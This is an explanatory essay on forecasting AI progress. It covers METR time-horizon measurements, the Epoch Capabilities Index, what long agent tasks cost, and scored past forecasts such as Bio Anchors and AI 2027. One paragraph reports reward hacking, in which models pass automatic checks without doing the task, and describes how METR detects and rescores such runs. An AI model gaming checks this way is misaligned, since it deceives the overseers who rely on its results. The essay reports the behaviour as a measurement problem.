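In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Many forecasters try to predict when models will manage a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings, which would take about 300 days at one doubling every 89 days and about 700 at one every 207 days. Counting from May 2026, models would reach the month-long horizon in March 2027 at the faster rate and in April 2028 at the slower one.

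The starting point of the extrapolation is nearly as uncertain as the slope. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows how many days it would take to reach a 167-hour horizon starting from 5, 16 and 66 hours.

| Horizon at the start | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 207-day doubling |
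|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 450 | 660 | 1,050 |
| 16 hours | 300 | 440 | 700 |
| 66 hours | 120 | 180 | 280 |

Published intervals can leave out uncertainty about the tasks used to measure models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, extends METR's trend lines to a work month and a work year. Its ranges come from resampling the models 10,000 times, so they reflect which models happen to be in the sample but not the uncertainty about METR's tasks.

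Requiring a higher success rate pushes the date later still. Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at 4 hours. A one-month horizon is 5.4 doublings from there, which would take about 480 days on the fast line and 1,110 on the slow one. So "AI that can do a month of work" could mean 2027 or 2029 on the same data.

### Long tasks and cheating

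METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its task set includes some tasks the model can do and some it cannot. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, and the other lengths are estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show the limit of its ability. METR's David Rein wrote of the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

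New and longer tasks would extend the scale, but they may not fit the old trend line. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with task length beyond the present range. If the slope flattened again, horizons would jump without much change in the models, and if it steepened, horizons would seem to stall.

Models sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches, language models and human reviewers, who decide whether to rescore them. Those decisions can change the estimated time horizon substantially. On the curve with β at 0.86, raising the success rate at the horizon from 50 to 60 percent lengthens the horizon by about 60 percent, equal to two months of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's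 ability, because the model may cheat on work it could have done honestly.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since each comes with full instructions and software can score the result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the results mean little because the tasks are too contrived and the sample of people timed on them was too small and biased. Kwa and colleagues had already tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. Unrealistic tasks might therefore overstate models' ability while leaving their measured rate of improvement about right. But even the messiest of these tasks was scored automatically.

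The people who set the times were new to the projects, unlike most employees. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The models' results fitted the newcomers' times better than the maintainers'.

METR's newest results concern work that software cannot score. According to Newsroom America, METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily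 on problems with checkable answers, so slower progress elsewhere would not be surprising. It is still uncertain how far the gains carry over to work without such answers, and a longer time horizon on coding tasks cannot settle the question.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and signs of acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main alternative to the time horizon. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number using item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. This method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models from the same results, so models can share a scale even if they took different tests. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, Epoch AI does not tie the index to an outside measure such as human working time. The index can therefore include benchmarks that nobody has timed humans on, but a gain of ten points has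 no everyday meaning.

Naam's rule of thumb for converting between ECI scores and METR's time horizons is that, among the models METR has tested, the 80 percent horizon doubled with each gain of about five ECI points. By this rule, the horizon would double every four months if ECI scores rose 15 points a year, and every seven months if they rose about 9. Forecasters use the rule for models beyond the range METR can measure well. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks 30 to 40 hours long. His estimate assumes the rule still holds beyond that range.

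The strongest recent claim that progress has sped up also rests on Anthropic's index. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research but called that share very uncertain.

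Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. Their finding does not flatly contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training larger models.

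The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump harder to defend. A single jump would bring every forecast date forward by the same number of months, whereas a doubled rate would halve the remaining wait for each ability.

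METR's time horizons suggest an acceleration starting in 2024. Anthropic's index suggests one starting in late 2025, relative to a period when horizons were already growing faster than before. If both are real, progress has sped up twice. The earlier acceleration has better support, because it appears with both sets of METR's tasks and anyone can reanalyse the data. But a doubling time of 89 days is probably too short to extrapolate for several years, since it comes from less than two years of models and depends heavily on which tasks METR included.

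### Results from real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents succeed at tasks in its own research. The estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

A logistic curve through each month's two points puts the 50 percent horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The same curves put the 80 percent horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These estimates are rough, especially at 80 percent, because the tasks in both groups are much longer than 16 minutes. They suggest that agents have become far better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

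Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data and one set of Google's published results. He puts the 80 percent horizon at 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, and calculates that estimates converted from the ECI are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. Judging by METR's comparison of contractors and staff, lack of context alone could explain a five- to eighteenfold gap, so much of the difference is still unexplained.

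However, an 80 percent horizon for real work can change for reasons other than the agents' ability. If more than one request in five is too vague to carry out, no model can reach 80 percent at any task length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but the size of that correction is a judgement. Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. A change in what researchers delegate could therefore move the average even if the agents stayed the same.

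### What long tasks cost

At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, up 62 percent in a month. The figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. Ord puts the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour, or $960 for an eight-hour day. OpenAI's costs are presumably below list price, and one researcher can run many agents at once, but spending on this scale raises the question of how much of the progress in long tasks comes from bigger budgets.

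Ord asked that question in December 2025. METR aims to measure a model's best performance, so it lets each model keep working until more computing brings no further improvement, and reports the horizon at that plateau regardless of cost. Over the seven years of the trend, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains offset some of this growth, but Ord thought it plausible that the cost of peak performance had also grown exponentially.

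He compares models by their "hourly" cost, which is the cost of attempting a task divided by the hours a person would need for it. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the hourly cost rises, and the best models become less cost-competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks.

His data come from a METR chart of horizon against spending. Each model has a point where its cost per hour of task length is lowest, and beyond it extra spending extends the horizon less and less. At that point the hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Near the plateau, where more spending barely extends the horizon, costs were often 10 to 100 times higher. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost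 $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt, and half its attempts failed. A person would cost $180 for the same task.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concludes that METR's trend partly results from spending that cannot keep rising, and that practical use will fall further behind the trend. He calls the evidence moderate, and it has considerable weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, which may make them look several times too expensive. Ord also compared hourly cost with horizon rather than with release date, so he showed that stronger models cost more per hour but not how fast that cost was rising.

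Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that every model in Ord's comparison had been among the best when it came out, so the chart could not show how the cost of a given horizon changed afterwards. Epoch estimated that this cost falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, o3's $350 would drop to the human rate of $120 in six to eight months, and GPT-5's $120 would drop to $13 in 12 to 17 months.

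Epoch's figures have weaknesses too. They come from benchmarks, where distilled models do unusually well, and Epoch concedes that these models are more brittle elsewhere. It also suspects that models below some size cannot handle long, varied work, however good their training. If so, the cost of a long task would fall quickly and then level off at the cost of running the smallest adequate model.

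The two sides also disagree about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Ord argues that it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer output, so every gain raises the cost of each later use. He bases his estimates on two charts that OpenAI published for o1. Using a hundred times as much computing to answer a mathematics test raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using a hundred times as much for training raised it only from about 33 to 66. The training line is about half as steep, so matching the larger gain would take four tenfold increases in training instead of two, or 10,000 times as much.

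Epoch agrees that the gains come largely with longer output but doubts the 10,000 figure. The charts have few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and in one smaller experiment a better training method more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope for o1 would reduce the figure from 10,000 to 100.

Epoch also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who argued that even the initial cost of a new ability matters only in comparison with what a person would charge. If a company will pay at most $60 an hour, half the human rate, GPT-5's useful horizon is between 45 minutes and two hours on Ord's figures. Even at 45 minutes, the price limit shortens the horizon by 1.4 doublings, which is about four months of progress on the 89-day line and nearly ten on the 207-day line. If the same is true of every new model, affordable horizons stay 1.4 doublings behind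 the record ones and grow just as fast. The gap widens only if peak performance becomes more expensive per hour with each generation, as Ord expects.

It is still disputed whether the cost of AI work per hour of task length is rising. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 3- to 18-fold annual rise in frontier costs, and METR's doubling times imply that the length of tasks models can complete grows 3.4- to 17-fold a year. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the hourly cost could be rising, steady or falling. A benchmark of short questions is also a poor guide to the cost of a two-day task. A forecaster who needs to know when AI will be cheap enough to use widely should add a delay to METR's trend. The evidence supports a delay of a few months to about a year and a half for tasks of an hour or two, but gives little basis for estimating the delay for week-long tasks.

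## Scored forecasts: what was predicted about AI and what happened

People have extended computing trends to forecast AI since the 1970s, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. In recent years, forecasters have recorded many short-range predictions about test scores, revenue and risks, and the outcomes of most of those for 2025 are now known.

### Moravec's computers and robots

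Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought machines would match human intelligence once cheap computers matched the brain's processing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), he estimated that power from the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. A program needs about a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the brain's power at 100 trillion instructions a second. Extending the trend in prices, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in the 2020s.

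Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looked back on how his forecasts had changed:

| When he made it | Operations a second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | Apollo-scale project costing billions | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | Supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
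| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The first two dates passed without human-level machines, but both depended on a huge project that nobody funded. He pushed the later dates back partly because he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold. On his 1974 chart, the cost of a transistor fell a hundredfold every decade, so that revision alone added ten years.

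Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that mark by 2004 with 1,100 linked Macintoshes that cost about $6 million. Grace (2015) found that hardware prices at the time were fairly consistent with Moravec's graph from the 1990s, at about $3 per billion operations a second where the graph implied $1. In 2022, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card that can do about 80 trillion operations a second. That is close to Moravec's target, though the card reaches this speed only on work it can split into many parallel parts.

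By then Moravec had lost some confidence in the trend. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, he said in 2009 that closing the gap would take another 20 to 30 years, apparently because he thought prices were falling more slowly. AI Impacts knew of no evidence for the slowdown.

The hardware has come well before the humanlike robots, though the 2020s are not over. Moravec was right that AI improves as researchers get faster machines, but he expected the research to wait until those machines were cheap. He argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. AI companies have since spent far more than that to train a single model, because they can copy it and sell its use to millions of people. Moravec had described this advantage of copying, but he did not conclude that it would justify the expensive machines.

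### OpenAI's 2018 trend

*AI and Compute*, which OpenAI published in 2018, found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. The increase from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from late 2017, was about 300,000-fold.

The growth in training computation that OpenAI reported in 2018 slowed almost at once. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly as much computation to train as AlphaGo Zero, whereas OpenAI's trend implied several hundred times as much. Since 2010, training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year. Extending OpenAI's trend for five years would have overestimated the growth by a factor of 60 to 200.

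The trend was too steep for anyone to keep paying for. If a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computation each year, spending on the largest run had to rise nearly ninefold a year, which would turn a $1 million run into one of more than $50 billion within five years. The trend was also steeper because the period ended with an unusually large run. Forecasters who expected training computation to keep growing fast after 2018 were right, but extrapolating the earlier rate gave estimates that were far too high.

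### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined trends of this kind into a forecast of transformative AI, now usually discussed as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. Her report, known as "Bio Anchors", had four main inputs:

- the computation needed to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020
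- the rate at which better algorithms would reduce that requirement
- the price of computation
- the amount a developer would spend on one training run

For the first input, Cotra used biology to make several estimates, or "anchors", of the compute required. For some, she started from the computing power of the human brain and varied the length of the tasks a model would have to learn, from seconds to years. For another, she counted all the computation done by animal brains over evolution. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and calculated when a developer could afford enough effective compute. The median date was in the early 2050s.

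The central requirement was about 10³⁵ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, and GPT-3 had used about 10²³. Effective compute therefore had to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. If it multiplies by g every year, the wait is

years = 12 / log₁₀ g

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post-mortem on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and that actual growth was 10.7-fold. Closing the gap takes 21.6 years at the expected rate and 11.7 at the actual rate, so counting from 2020, the date moves from about 2042 to 2032.

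Alexander attributes the error mainly to the estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30 percent a year and Epoch AI later put at about 200 percent. Correcting that number alone raises the growth rate from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold a year and shortens the wait to 13 years, which is most of the way to the fully corrected answer.

Cotra had relied largely on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers needed about 44 times less computation to match AlexNet's 2012 performance, a halving roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise directly for something nobody had yet built. She warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Using the paper's rate of about 70 percent a year without her adjustment would still have closed only a third of the gap (on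 a logarithmic scale). Matching AlexNet was an old and easy target, and efficiency improves much faster at the frontier, just as prices fall fastest for new abilities.

### The report card behind the post-mortem

Alexander took his comparison from John Crox's 2025 report card on a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy had extended her framework to include the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. The report card is very probably *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which updates Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data and also arrives at about 2030. However, it gives different growth rates from Alexander's, with 2.5-fold a year expected and about 12-fold observed.

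| Comparison | Expected growth | Years to close the gap | Later estimate of growth | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's post-mortem | 3.6-fold | 21.6 (2042) | 10.7-fold | 11.7 (2032) |
| *Takeoff speeds update* | 2.5-fold | 30.2 (2050) | 12-fold | 11.1 (2031) |

The 2.5-fold rate comes much closer to reproducing Cotra's original date. Alexander also gives 3.6 as Epoch's estimate of growth in physical computation, before any gains from algorithms. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to prefer the report card's number, even though that number describes Davidson's model and neither model assumed a perfectly constant rate.

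The choice also affects which error looks most serious. Davidson's settings imply that physical computation would grow about 1.9-fold a year, but it grew four- to fivefold. On those figures, he underestimated growth in computation by a factor of at least 2.1 and growth from algorithms by a factor of 2.3, so the two errors were about equally serious. Alexander, by contrast, thinks Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation. Algorithmic progress was a large error in both accounts, but it was clearly the main one only in Alexander's.

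The move to 2030 also came only partly from better growth rates. Entering Epoch's figures into Davidson's model moved the date of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, a factor of 5,000, on the assumption that models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. The report card concedes that this percentage is hard to support with data. The two changes together gave late 2028, and the 2030 figure is an average that allows for growth slowing.

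The post-mortem can test Cotra's inputs but not yet her date, because AGI has not arrived. Her date looks late compared with forecasts of an earlier arrival, but those are also untested. Even the "observed" growth depends on estimates of algorithmic progress that still vary by a factor of ten.

### How the critics did

The anchors turned out to matter little, although many critics objected to them and they did look strange. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible brain-based anchor barely changed the result. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by one year at 10.7-fold, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

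Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the method was unsound because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such shift so far, and considers the nearest candidate, the 2024 turn to models that reason at length before answering, too small to count. Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come before 2050 either way, since researchers would look for a new paradigm if deep learning was going to take that long. If AGI arrives in the next decade or so, he will have been right about the date, though present evidence suggests it will not have needed the new paradigm he expected.

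The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the model as an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law has mattered less than this description implies, because the growth came mostly from spending and algorithms. His more damaging criticism, made almost in passing, was that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did best, though he had two more years of data. He expected faster algorithmic progress and argued that Cotra should have treated growth rates as uncertain and changing over time instead of fixing them. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Wider ranges for the growth rates would have raised that figure and might have shown which input most needed checking.

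In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. A reader pointed out in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that she gave about five reasons for the change and that none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress, so she had corrected the date without finding what Alexander considers the main mistake.

### Early benchmark forecasts

In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores one year ahead from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting competitions. At the time, the best model scored about 7 percent on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1 percent and models reached 67.5 percent. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

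The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found the same bias over a longer period. Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the rest experts. FRI later checked four questions about AI progress up to 2025, three on benchmark scores and one on whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and experts about 25 percent. For the Olympiad gold standard, which AI systems reached in 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent. Superforecasters were therefore further off than the experts, although four related questions are a small sample.

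Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast all kinds of events, has a larger collection of AI questions. Its own staff reviewed the resolved ones in 2023 and found that the forecasts were better than chance. However, when questions ask when something will happen, an early review can make unbiased forecasts seem too late. If forecasters are right on average about a hundred such dates, the only questions resolved after two years will be those where the event came soon, and in many of these it will have come earlier than forecast. Questions about a score on a fixed date, like Steinhardt's, avoid this problem.

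### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The largest recent set of forecasts comes from AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which asked people around the end of 2024 what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. This was far from a random sample, and if expecting such machines soon makes people overestimate progress, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

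| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; skilled human = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
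| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record to 24 percent and the SWE-bench record to about 72 percent, so some people forecast from a much higher starting point than others. The median forecast for SWE-bench was too high. Across all of Epoch's runs, models had solved only 87 percent of the problems at least once, and the forecast would have required a single model to solve more than that. On Cybench, some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores because such scores might suggest dangerous hacking abilities.

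The revenue forecast was too low by nearly a factor of two, partly because the survey's baseline was out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of the end-of-year figure, which was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecaster's 3.4-fold growth to the end-of-year figure gives $21.8 billion, which removes about half the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

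The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcomes, is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or 0.26. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The forecasters' main mistake was doubting that models could give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons.

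People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's test scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later, so accuracy on those scores gives little reason to trust one group over the other on timelines. The groups disagree partly about what the scores mean. Someone can expect rapid gains on every benchmark and still think that automating real jobs will take decades.

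### Cotra tries again

Cotra came third in the survey. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that her December 2024 forecasts for 2025 were too high for almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Four years earlier, by contrast, she had underestimated algorithmic progress. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was little better than the median.

A January 2026 forecast predicted that METR's longest 50 percent time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) had replaced that forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours by December, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours in February.

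She traced the error to her choice of trend. Starting from five hours, her rule of thumb of two doublings a year gave 20 hours, and she had added only a little for signs of faster growth. The trend since 2024, as first estimated, would have given 43 hours, and the trend within 2025 alone would have given 54. She concluded that the trend from one recent year would have been a better guide than the trend from seven years. That was probably true this time, but OpenAI's 2018 trend shows the risk of extending a short, steep record. METR's estimates above 16 hours are also too noisy to establish how far off her original forecast was.

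### AI 2027 against its first year

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so the scenario was never simply the group's best guess.

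AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. The authors scored the pace of progress on each measurable prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff ran from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

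The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category equally gives 58 to 66 percent, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The authors preferred equal category weights because seven of the 15 predictions concern computation, which was mostly on schedule. At 84 percent, the takeoff would start in about May 2027, about seven months earlier than at 65 percent.

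Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than predicted. The scenario had the top score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. In a later discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation looked about on track.

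METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central curve for a 2027 takeoff, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error, so whether progress appears ahead of the scenario or behind it depends on which curve is used.

The grade for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research, is even harder to interpret. A METR trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of the starting level of uplift. One of them explained in a reply to AI Futures Project readers that their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025. The poor grade therefore reflects a mistaken starting point more than slow progress, and good data on uplift barely exist.

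Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. He reviewed it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, where he connects the "bureaucracies" of models he had imagined for 2022 with what developers now call agent scaffolding. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and he expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. The same article says he expected AI-generated propaganda to develop faster than it did.

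### Too slow or too fast

Sorting these forecasts by subject gives errors in both directions in every row:

| Subject | Too slow | About right | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and training computation | Davidson's growth in computation | Moravec's computer prices, most of AI 2027's computation | OpenAI's 2018 trend, if extended |
| Benchmarks | MATH in 2022, FRI's questions, Cybench | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified |
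| Company finances | AI Digest revenue | AI 2027's revenue for OpenAI | AI 2027's valuation for OpenAI |
| Effects and risks | OpenAI's biological and chemical risk rating | AI 2027's unreliable but useful agents | Public concern, AI propaganda, research uplift |

The benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022 generally underestimated AI progress, but those for 2025, made by a group expecting very fast progress, were about right on average. Forecasters may have learned from the earlier surprises, but the groups also differed, since Hypermind and FRI recruited generalists while the AI Digest attracted people who already followed AI closely. Nobody put the same questions to both groups in both periods.

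The opposite claim, that AI forecasts are always hype, draws most of its support from predictions of human-level AI. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several that failed. Elon Musk expected that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could. Both predicted too early a date, but that is the only error anyone can detect until AGI exists. Someone who predicted in 2020 that AGI would arrive in 2060 may turn out to be much further off than Musk, but nobody can score that forecast yet.

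The clearest recent underestimate was of revenue, which Cotra and the survey's median forecaster both put too low by nearly a factor of two. On public concern and propaganda, people expected society to react faster than it did. Forecasters have therefore misjudged the speed of AI's effects on the world in both directions, so test scores cannot be used as a proxy for those effects.

### Who kept score

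Most of the graders had an interest in the result. Moravec and Cotra reviewed their own forecasts, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. Alexander, who praised Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts and judged Cotra's dates too late, co-wrote *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project also helped write the analysis of the AI Digest survey. Interested graders can still grade honestly. The AI Futures Project chose the average that made its scenario look worse, and it published its list of predictions and results so that others could check it. But interested graders also decide which claims to count and how to read the vague ones.

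Some predictions were hard to grade. *AI 2027* said that developers would update models "frequently". One reader took this to mean every day or week, while the authors pointed to more frequent model releases. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that claims about alignment (whether a model really has the aims its developers intended) cannot be tested until something goes wrong. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the survey question about it never got an answer. Moravec's best-known prediction is also still open. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he said he expected robots as smart as people by 2040.

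Sceptics have made fewer forecasts that can be scored. A prediction that progress will soon hit a wall can't be scored unless it names a test and a date. Taelin did make a precise offer, and he was publicly proved wrong. The scored record therefore overrepresents people who expect enough change to write it down, and it is weak evidence of how well those who expected less would have done.

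## Surveys and experiments: how people judge fast trends

Forecasters who look at the same chart of AI progress can give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart. Poor intuition about compounding, which psychologists have measured since the 1970s, may explain some of that gap. The wording of survey questions explains more of it. Forecasters also differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, and how soon they expect the trends to change.

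### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a compounding quantity grows. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a rising series and asked them to continue it by intuition. In a series like theirs, the values for five successive years are 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, each about 2.7 times the last. Five years later, the value is 22,026. Ninety percent of participants estimated less than half the correct value.

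Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe these answers with a simple model. The correct way to continue the series is to multiply by e^b each year, where b is the growth rate. People instead behave as if they multiply by

α × e^(βb)

with α usually close to 1 and β about 0.20 for lists of numbers and 0.04 for graphs. In the example b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.20 predicts 148 × e^(0.2 × 5), or about 400. Someone looking at a graph predicts about 180.

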